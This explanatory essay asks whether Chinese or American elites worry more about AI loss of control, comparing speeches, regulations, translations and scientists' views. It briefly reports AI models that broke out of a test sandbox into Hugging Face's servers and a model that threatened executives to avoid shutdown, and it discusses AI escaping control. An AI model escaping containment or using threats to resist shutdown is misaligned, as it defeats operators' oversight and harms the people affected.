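# Do Chinese leaders worry more than American leaders about losing control of AI?

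## What the claim of a gap says

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, and their governments compete over the chips and data centres these models need. Since about 2024, some think tanks, scholars and journalists have argued that the two countries' leaders also differ in how much they fear the technology. The popular version of the argument is that Chinese leaders worry more than American leaders about losing control of AI.

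Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system that acts against their intentions. Scientists disagree about how likely that is. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, has put the chance of AI escaping control completely at 10 to 20 percent. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that people who expect a machine takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) cited both men in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), published on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Zhong then gave a Chinese version of the popular claim, that American policy follows the market, pays little attention to safety and could well send AI off the rails. Zhong also criticised the European Union for regulating so strictly that innovation suffers. Headlines outside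 China have drawn a similar contrast between China and the United States. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), on the September summit in Washington, contrasted Xi Jinping's call for safeguards with Donald Trump's resistance to curbs.

Statements by Xi and Trump in November 2026 show why the popular claim is hard to accept or dismiss outright. On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States would not allow anything to "control and stifle SI" (short for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI), according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). These two statements seem to support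 the claim. But on 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", according to the blogger jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Xi had also used his own speech to the Asia-Pacific leaders to call AI an engine of growth and ask for wider adoption.

### Level, direction and conduct

Part of the difficulty is that one sentence about who "worries more" can carry three different claims.

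The claim of a gap can be about level, direction or conduct. The claim about level is that Chinese elites now take loss of control more seriously than American elites do. Elites here are the people whose views can change national AI policy, from top leaders to senior scientists and heads of AI companies. The claim about direction is that concern rose in China and fell in the United States during 2024 and 2025, when the Chinese government added safety language to its documents and the American government turned to competition. The claim about conduct is that leaders in one country would give up speed, money or advantage to reduce the risk, and leaders in the other would not.

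Any of these can be true while the others are false. Chinese concern could have risen from almost nothing, and American concern could have fallen from a high level, with Chinese concern still the lower of the two. The claim about direction also covers a particular period, so it can be true of that period but out of date now. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that in June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme for evaluating the most advanced models, which does not look like a further fall in concern.

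The three claims also need different evidence. Comparing levels of worry requires the same kind of statement from both countries at about the same date. Showing a change over time requires the same kind of statement from one country at two dates. Statements of either sort are weak evidence for the claim about conduct, which requires a decision that involves giving something up. The September 2026 summit was an opportunity for such a decision. Channing Lee notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank concerned with technological rivalry, that the summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but that neither side agreed to slow anything down.

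Measures that slow only the rival do not count as restraint. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended tighter limits on chip sales to China and called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His position may reflect real worry about AI, but the limits do little to slow American developers.

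### Loss of control and other AI risks

Officials in both countries talk about AI risk constantly, but most of what they say is about risks other than loss of control. An incident from July 2026 illustrates what loss of control means. In Zhong's account, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could find and exploit security flaws. The researchers had relaxed the models' safety limits but still blocked direct access to the internet. The models got past that barrier, inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers, all without being told to. OpenAI said the models had focused too narrowly on their goal.

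This meets part of the definition, since the models acted against their operators' intentions and the containment failed. People like Hinton worry about a case in which the operators also cannot stop or correct the system.

Two questions help sort other statements: whose purpose does the system serve when the harm occurs, and can anyone still switch it off? The table gives an example of each kind of risk. Four come from Qing Yuan's (青原) November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The example on political control comes from China's 2022 regulation on "deep synthesis", meaning AI-made text, sound and images, as quoted in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023). The one on jobs comes from the State Council's August 2025 guidelines on "AI+", a programme for spreading AI through the economy.

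| Risk | How the harm comes about | Official wording (Chinese texts in translation) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The system pursues an aim that its operators did not intend, and they cannot stop it | Qing Yuan: AI may "develop goals inconsistent with human expectations" |
| Misuse | A person directs a working system to do harm | Qing Yuan: criminals used AI for "automated penetration attacks" on city water and power systems |
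| Accident in an ordinary system | A defect causes damage; people can switch the system off and repair it | Qing Yuan: "the same defect harmed companies in dozens of countries" |
| Military escalation | Automated warning or command pushes a crisis along faster than people can judge it | Qing Yuan: "algorithmic misjudgement can very easily drive rapid escalation of a conflict" |
| Job loss | The system works as intended and employers need fewer people | State Council: strengthen "employment risk assessment" for uses of AI |
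| Threat to political control | AI spreads information or organises people in ways that rulers cannot manage | Deep synthesis regulation, in Sheehan: content must "adhere to the correct political direction" |

Some statements are hard to place in any such scheme. Bessent reported after Shenzhen that both presidents wanted humans "always" involved in military decisions that AI makes. This sounds like a worry about loss of control, but it belongs under military escalation because it concerns who may launch an attack. A general could approve every strike that a perfectly obedient system proposes and still start a war by mistake. Trump's remark in Shenzhen that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management could refer to any row of the table. Quotations that vague are weak evidence about loss of control in either direction and are best left unsorted.

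### The two meanings of *anquan*

Chinese sources are also hard to interpret because *anquan* (安全) is the ordinary word for both "safety", meaning freedom from accidents, and "security", meaning protection from threats, including threats to Party rule. Sheehan encountered this ambiguity in China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what users see online. The rules require developers to complete an "algorithm *anquan* self-assessment report", where *anquan* could be translated with either word.

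Translating *anquan* as "safety" can suggest a concern about loss of control that the Chinese text does not contain. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw the pledge as a sign that leading developers in both countries agree on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, was sceptical and compared the pledge with standards on AI *anquan* that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued in March 2025 with input from 10 of the 17 companies. The standards require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it every month and guard against 31 main risks.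 Violations of "core socialist values", such as "undermining national unity and social stability", are first on the list.

Colville's reading of the standards is convincing, but it is weaker evidence of what the companies meant by the pledge. A developer can worry about both censors and runaway models, and some of the 31 risks would be familiar to regulators anywhere. The reading does establish that the phrase "AI safety" in an English translation is not evidence of concern about loss of control until someone has checked which harms the document lists.

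Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and miss a warning about losing control of AI. In Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi asks both countries to guard against the "security risks" of AI, in the same sentence as the appeal for human control. An American who reads only the first half will think of hackers and spies. Qing Yuan's sentence about AI developing its own goals also mentions a major *anquan* risk that could threaten human survival, and "security risk" would be an odd English translation of that. Chinese has a more specific term, *shikong* (失控), "out of control", which Zhong used in the title of the July commentary. It is a better clue than *anquan*, though the surrounding sentence still has to make clear what is out of whose control.

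Even the phrase "human control" is ambiguous. SCSP asked whose control Xi has in mind, and pointed to a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that hostile forces might use synthetic video and automated accounts to sharpen social divisions, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. Readers will draw quite different conclusions from the same speech depending on whether they take "control" in Chen's sense or Hinton's.

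AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but the US government has used "super intelligence" for AI in general since a September 2026 executive order. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) discussed the order. When Trump asked Xi in Shenzhen for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence", he probably meant ordinary AI as well as anything beyond human ability.

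### How much weight a statement carries

The two governments announce policy through different channels, and a sentence can bind a whole bureaucracy in one channel and nobody in another.

The text that carries the most weight in China is a decision of a Party plenum, which is a full meeting of the Central Committee. The committee has about 200 full members and formally leads the Party between congresses. A plenum decision sets the direction for years, and ministries and provinces have to act on it. Other Central Committee documents have similar influence. For example, according to Sheehan's chronology, a Central Committee outline of December 2020 was the first Party policy document to call specifically for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and binding regulations on both followed within two years.

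Politburo study sessions come next. The Party's top leaders hear a lecture from an expert, Xi gives a speech, and state media publish a summary. The sessions don't create rules, but officials learn from them what Xi wants them to take seriously. Regulations from the Cyberspace Administration and the ministries carry less political authority, but companies must obey them. The regulations are narrow, so they are good evidence about particular risks.

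A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting. It carefully records what that government wants others to think its leader said, but it isn't binding, and the other side's account may differ. After the September summit, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said Beijing respected Trump's choice of words, which is a much weaker statement than agreeing to use them.

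Party journals rank lower, except when they print a leader's own speech. A signed essay in *Qiushi* shows what the Party's editors consider acceptable to say, but it does not commit a ministry. jacquesthibs noted that some may read the November essay as the journal's own view. Commentary on the journal's website, such as Zhong's, and scientists' views in the state press carry even less weight. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the headline "Better slow than sorry", but no policy followed from that headline alone.

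Non-binding frameworks are the hardest to rank. Expert committees and standards bodies write them, and companies face no direct penalty for ignoring them. But they often describe loss of control more fully than documents with more authority do, and regulators can later turn their wording into requirements. A government-linked committee wrote in 2021 that humans should keep control over AI, years before Xi pressed Trump on the point.

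In the United States, a statute passed by Congress carries the most weight and binds AI companies nationwide. State legislatures also make binding law, as California did in 2025 for developers of the most advanced models, but a state law shows little about federal leaders' views. Executive orders rank below federal statutes. They direct federal agencies and bind companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. A later president can cancel them, as Trump did with Joe Biden's main AI order in January 2025. Their content varies widely. The June 2026 order set up a voluntary evaluation scheme for companies, and the September order changed a name. Action plans rank next and list what an administration intends to do, but most items need a further order, rule or budget before they take effect.

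Presidential speeches show priorities and can prompt agencies to act, but they don't change rules by themselves. IANS noted that Trump's remarks to the Asia-Pacific leaders, as circulated by the press pool, named no new executive action, bill or rule. The wording of a speech can also be uncertain. IANS reported that Trump opposed "robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reported, in Turkish, that he opposed "globalist regulation". The difference matters because a president who objects only to globalist rules might accept national ones.

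The president's social media posts and other short written statements are quicker and less reliable. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Two days later there was an agreement on a safety channel. Congressional hearings don't commit the government to anything, but they record the worries of individual legislators and the testimony of scientists and company heads.

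Comparisons between the two countries should use the same kind of source from each. Xi's words in a readout should be compared with Trump's prepared remarks, and a Chinese regulation with an American statute or agency rule. Comparing a Central Committee decision with an offhand social media post will almost always show a gap. American officials also contradict each other in public, while Chinese officials mostly settle their differences before publication, so the American record will look less consistent even if both groups are equally worried.

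### Why planners care

People who design deterrence or agreements between the two states have to guess how much each side's leaders worry about losing control of AI. Under one proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each state would threaten to sabotage the other's project to deter it from a bid for superintelligence. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the idea interesting but dependent on several assumptions. Chinese leaders would have a reason to stop an American project if they thought the system might escape, but if they feared only falling behind, they would have a reason to build faster. Negotiators face a similar problem. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the September summit, and PBS News' *A global AI safety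 strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described two governments that each see the other as the problem. American negotiators may offer a slowdown that Beijing never matches if they overestimate Chinese concern, or fail to make an offer that Beijing would have accepted if they underestimate it.

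## Whose views count as elite views

Whether Chinese or American elites seem more worried about losing control of AI can depend on whose views are compared. Researchers at American AI companies sound far more worried than their Chinese counterparts do. But in the prepared remarks that Xi and Trump gave in November 2026, Xi sounds more worried. Seven groups in each country have some influence on national AI policy. They exert it in different ways, and outsiders hear much more from some than from others.

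| Group | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Top leaders | Set the line that ministries and provinces must follow. Outsiders see edited speeches and readouts. | The president signs orders, picks agency heads and can veto bills. Outsiders hear speeches, interviews and posts, often unedited. |
| Security officials | Guard against threats to Party rule and advise the leadership. They publish occasional essays and public warnings. | Advise the president on threats and on foreign access to technology. They testify to Congress and brief reporters anonymously. |
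| Economic and technology ministries | Write and enforce most AI rules. They publish regulations and standards, and officials speak at conferences. | The Commerce Department controls chip exports and runs the federal centre for AI testing. Cabinet secretaries give frequent interviews. |
| Legislators | Pass laws that the Party leadership has already approved. They air proposals at the annual session in March. | Can bind companies by law, in Congress and in the states. They hold hearings and publish bills. |
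| Senior scientists | Sit on advisory committees and brief officials. Outsiders read their papers, talks and joint statements with foreigners. | Testify and give advice. They sign open letters and talk to the press. |
| Company heads | Build the models and meet Xi or the premier when invited. They speak at product launches and to investors. | Build the most capable models, lobby, and have access to the president. They publish essays and testify. |
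| Company researchers | Have almost no say over policy. They publish papers and speak at conferences. | Have little say over policy and some over their employers. They post online, resign in public and talk to reporters. |

Some people belong in two rows. Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu (Z.ai in English), is also a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Dean Ball worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025 and was at OpenAI a year later.

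*PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, gathers doubts about AI from across the Chinese establishment. The Ministry of State Security warned that "poisoned data" could mislead public opinion. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, thought large models were overrated and still some way from being real production tools. Economists worried about lost jobs and about provinces duplicating each other's projects. Of the many people Fu quoted, only the scientists Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi raised anything close to loss of control. On the American side, Bessent expressed fear of a rival when he said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

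### A sample of worried people

*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, July 2024) compares the two countries more directly. It compiles public statements by senior academics, company experts, policymakers and officials. For China, Wasil and Durgin first searched for 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. They took further search terms from the results, such as "existential risk" and "alignment" (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend). Their American search was similar but favoured policymakers and testimony to government bodies. In both countries they looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks.

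Some experts in both countries have worried about AGI, about systems escaping human control, and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself so fast that it far surpasses human intelligence. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. Fang Binxing, an architect of China's internet censorship system, wrote in 2020 that machines defending a "right to survive" might fight human beings. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, told a Senate committee that an AI system whose goal implied its own survival could escape control within a few years. Representative Don Beyer thought even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too large to ignore.

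This is good evidence that the worry existed in both countries by mid-2024. It can't show how common the worry was, because the selection rule excluded anyone who dismissed it. A scientist with LeCun's views would have been left out, however influential. Wasil and Durgin acknowledged that their method was subjective, that they had not tried to describe the debate over how likely the risks are, and that they could not access private discussions. They described the Chinese scholars who fear existential risks as an "influential minority", but their method provides no count to support either word.

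The American and Chinese examples also come from different kinds of sources. Three of the five American examples on safety come from members of Congress. None of the seven Chinese examples comes from a named politician; four are from scientists and three are from a single standards document. In a comparison of legislators alone, the Americans would therefore have appeared more worried in 2024, although Chinese legislators have little freedom to raise a fear before the leadership does. The American example that uses the words "loss of control" comes from Bengio, who works in Montreal.

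None of these works contains a survey of elites in both countries using the same questions, which would be much better evidence. Fu cites a survey by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which most experts took a negative view of developing large language models, but it covered only China and predates the country's first AI chatbot. For *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) consulted a dozen experts on China and AI. They study the Chinese elite from outside, so their answers are informed opinion about what that elite thinks, not a sample of its views.

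### Six Chinese scientists

The case for Chinese concern often rests on statements by a handful of senior scientists. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, is the most alarmed of them. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, he said that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A year later he described a model that had sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down.

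Zeng Yi warned the UN Security Council in 2023 that advanced AI might cause human extinction. He also signed that year's one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Xue Lan is a policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the government advisory committee behind the 2021 call for human control of AI, and he co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Both men clearly fear loss of control in the strict sense.

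The other three are harder to classify. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay based mostly on Chinese-language sources, examines their remarks in detail. Zhang Bo, who helped to found the field in China in 1978, said in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". The remark is less alarming in context, because Zhang was talking about neural networks that are unreliable and hard to explain, and the dangers he stressed at the time were biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise AI's risks.

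Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he hoped that a "superbrain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity and would carry evolution to a more magnificent stage, though he admitted he might be too optimistic. He later wrote about how AGI might evade control, and in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. By 2025 he was arguing that people should build stronger shields and leave the spear sharp. Logogram points out that his laboratory has produced little safety research.

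Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has done more in practice. He proposes an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, like a 45-degree line on a graph. His laboratory has one of the largest groups of AI safety researchers in China and runs some of the country's best tests for dangerous capabilities. Logogram is less impressed by SafeWork-R1, a model that Zhou presents as safe by design, because it seems to be trained in much the same way as other models.

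A count of six worried scientists would include one who once hoped machines would improve on humanity and another whose best-known warning was mainly about unreliable software. Zhou's rule would also permit very fast development, as long as safety kept up.

### Whether the leadership listens

All of these scientists have some standing with the state. Xi sent Yao a public letter of praise in 2024, though it was for his scientific work. Zeng belongs to a national committee on AI governance. But governments consult many people whose advice they ignore, so their access is weak evidence that these scientists influence policy.

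The best-documented test of whose views count is the founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs it from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. A few Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic AI risks since the late 2010s. In November 2023, Britain invited China to a summit on the most advanced AI at Bletchley Park, where the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that evaluate advanced AI models. Some of China's leading experts wanted China to have one too.

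Chinese supporters of a national AI safety institute spent more than a year getting one. When the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The following month a Party plenum called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*, which some people took as encouragement. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up their own institutes and websites, apparently hoping to become the national body. CnAISDA was launched in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit, as a network of existing institutions with Tsinghua at its centre. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, described it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and said it had government support.

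The worried scientists got their concerns into the Chinese institute's launch document, which includes a call for early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control. This is fairly strong evidence that Yao's circle can shape what China says abroad.

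The evidence of influence at home is much weaker. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget at CnAISDA, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models, and its website seemed to be only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. One member is an industrial development centre with little connection to AI, which may have been included to argue for growth. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supported CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

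Singer and colleagues also thought that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership, because in April 2025 a Politburo study session on AI warned of "unprecedented" risks. That is plausible, but similar wording can't establish who persuaded whom, and the leaders could have got the same ideas from ministries or foreign reports. Sheehan was more cautious in September 2026. He told Thompson that Americans fit every new development into a story about approaching AGI, and that China's political leaders had not been drawn to that conclusion. Qing Yuan's essay on human survival appeared in *Qiushi* two months later, so Sheehan's judgment may already need some revision.

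### Company heads and their staff

Company heads give a different picture of China. In 2026 several of them talked openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. Anthropic, an American developer, has warned that this would raise the risk of losing control. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that in March Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI model, told policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year.

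By September, Tang Jie had announced that an agent running on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 model had designed, debugged and optimised the software that serves another Zhipu model to users. It worked on a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips and tripled the system's output in under two weeks, according to the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻's *智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展* (2026) ("Zhipu's Tang Jie discloses first progress on RSI"). Zhipu added that its system could not yet design and train the next model by itself.

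Days later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further and presented recursive self-improvement as the specific path to superintelligence, according to a report from the company's annual conference by 李 (2026), *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* ("Alibaba's three plans for machine thinking at 1,000 times the human total"). Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max model had spent more than a month designing experiments, building training data and finding its own defects, with no human involvement. It completed 33 cycles, and its score on a widely used index of model ability rose from 40 to 45, according to the company's press release in LiveNews.co.nz, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). That month, researchers from Chinese universities and technology companies also published a report on recursive self-improvement, "The Last AI Built by Humans", which CNA described in *Chinese researchers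 map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

Little in these announcements suggests fear, though Tang is a partial exception. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang considers self-improvement both a critical route to AGI and a source of new risks for human oversight.

There are several explanations for the calm. jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence, though Wu's speech doesn't fit that well. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms see themselves as fast followers who can reuse whatever American companies learn about alignment and security. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to come through contact with the physical world, without a sudden intelligence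 explosion in software, which would give them less reason to fear losing control overnight. The setting matters too, because Alibaba was addressing customers and Zhipu is listed in Hong Kong, and few executives would use such an occasion to discuss the risk of losing control of their product.

American company leaders do give such warnings. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought a genuine loss of control "entirely possible if we do not act". Axios' *The scariest AI reality* (2025) noted that Elon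 Musk has put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent while spending billions on his own model.

The staff of Anthropic and OpenAI include some of the people most worried about AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Hubinger was supporting Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that others had already quit over similar concerns in February. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quoted a source who described "a lot of real concern internally" among researchers after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

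The broadest account, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026), appeared in November and drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

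Two dozen sources can't show what share of several thousand employees feel this way, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But Pachocki and Hubinger hold senior posts and signed their names, so at least some senior staff share the worry.

Not all of this worry counts as elite worry. Heads of AI companies and their chief scientists influence national policy through their release decisions and their access to officials. An ordinary researcher can influence it only by alarming someone more powerful, and as of September researchers had not alarmed Bessent. If the companies are included, the American elite looks more worried than the Chinese elite. Limiting the sample to the executive branch excludes nearly all of these people and makes the case for greater Chinese concern much stronger.

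### What reaches an English reader

Censorship and self-censorship remove part of the Chinese evidence. A Chinese engineer who thought their employer was reckless would risk much more than Coxon did by saying so publicly, so the silence of staff at Chinese companies is only weak evidence that they are calm. The same pressure can also make people sound more worried than they are, because now that Xi has called for human control of AI, it is safer to agree with him than to call the fear silly.

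Logogram sensibly notes that Chinese experts rarely contradict the Party's position and sometimes repeat a message on instruction, but have considerable freedom when the leadership has not made up its mind. Early statements, such as Huang's in 2015, are therefore better evidence of sincere belief than anything said after the Politburo took up the subject. Logogram also doubts that the warnings are propaganda for foreigners, since most were in Chinese and for Chinese audiences, though some experts may comment on AI safety mainly to look farsighted.

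American evidence probably errs in the other direction, overstating worry. Journalists are more likely to cover researchers who resign in fear than those who are content with their work. Companies may also gain from frightening claims, and Chow noted that some critics regard Anthropic's warnings about self-improvement as marketing hype. But administration officials who fear loss of control have an incentive to play it down, because they work for a president who has campaigned against curbs on AI.

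Translators and analysts then make their own selection of views. Wasil and Durgin searched for extreme risks and used existing English translations where they could find them. Logogram picked three scientists partly because they were among the most vocal on safety, and Fu sought out sceptics. These choices are reasonable, but someone who read only the first two would think that Chinese experts dwell on runaway AI, while someone who read only Fu would think they mostly worry about waste and jobs.

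Leaks avoid some of these filters because the speaker did not prepare the words for publication. A leak from May 2026 contained private remarks to investors by Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. According to Thompson, the remarks revealed how committed Liang is to building AGI.

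## What China's top leaders have said

Since 2018, Xi Jinping has said in published speeches and readouts that AI should stay "controllable". His earliest known use of the Chinese term for loss of control was in January 2026, in reference to new technologies in general. His first known use of the term for AI specifically was in July 2026.

The table lists the main statements by Xi, Premier Li Qiang and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, together with the 2024 plenum decision. The English wording for 2018, 2024 and April 2025 comes from *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum of specialists organised by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

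| Date | Speaker and audience | Words, in translation | Risk meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Xi to the Politburo | "safe, reliable, and controllable" | Unspecified |
| July 2024 | Central Committee plenum to the Party and state | "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety" | Unspecified |
| 21 January 2025 | Ding to the World Economic Forum, Davos | "disorderly competition" | Rivalry between states |
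| April 2025 | Xi to the Politburo | "unprecedented risks and challenges" | Unspecified |
| 26 July 2025 | Li to the World AI Conference, Shanghai | a framework with "broad consensus" | Unspecified |
| 30 January 2026 | Xi to the Politburo | "technology out of control" | Loss of control, but of new technologies in general |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi to scientists and officials, Beijing | "double-edged sword" | Unspecified |
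| 17 July 2026 | Xi to foreign leaders and delegates, Shanghai | "forestall loss of control" | Loss of control of AI |

### From "controllable" to "out of control"

Leaders' use of the word "controllable" (*kekong*, 可控) is weak evidence of any particular fear. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a second forum held in July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin points out that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi used it in two senses at the April 2025 session. He wanted AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, and chips and basic software to be "independent and controllable" (自主可控), which means free of foreign suppliers who could cut China off. Counting the word in leaders' speeches would therefore measure worry about American export controls along with worry about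 AI.

The 2024 plenum decision is authoritative but brief on this subject. Oversight of AI *anquan* was only one item in it, and Ding later said at Davos that the plenum had introduced more than 300 important reform measures. Li's 2025 appeal for countries to agree on a framework for governing AI "as soon as possible" is even vaguer. He could have wanted this because he feared runaway AI, or because he feared that other countries would write the rules without China. The conference also issued Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes both the opportunities and the risks of AI as unprecedented, but Xi had already used that word in April.

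The January 2026 speech is more informative, but the first public account of it left out Xi's examples of risk. The Politburo had met to study "future industries", which for the Party include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and AI-driven robots. In the readout released at the time, as translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, Xi asks officials only to "guard against related risks". *Qiushi* published the full speech, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Planning ahead for future industries"), about four months later. In it, Xi tells officials to prepare for new kinds of risk and gives three examples: technology out of control (技术失控), breaches of ethics and misuse of data.

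So Xi did speak of loss of control behind closed doors before July 2026. He did not necessarily mean control of AI, since the list of industries also included biomanufacturing. The four-month delay also makes the older readouts a less reliable guide to what he said. If the Party's editors cut the phrase in January 2026, they may have cut something like it in April 2025 too, so its absence from that readout is only weak evidence that Xi never used it.

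On 17 July 2026 Xi spoke in person at the World AI Conference for the first time. The full text of his keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance* (2026), is available in Chinese and English. Near the end, Xi said that with AI advancing so fast, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese text uses *shikong* (失控), the specific term for loss of control. Arcesati considers this Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. Earlier in the speech, he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines" and called for measures to prevent "abuses and malicious use" and to keep AI "always under human control". Since he listed misuse separately, he probably meant something else by human control.

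Xi did not explain how control might be lost. Experts working under China's internet regulator had done so almost two years earlier, in a safety framework described in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Arcesati is not convinced that Xi shares Western safety researchers' worry about AI pursuing its own aims. One clue that he does is his phrase "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which may separate flaws inside a model from harms that come from its use. But his sentence about loss of control could also be about governments falling behind, because the words just before it concern regulation.

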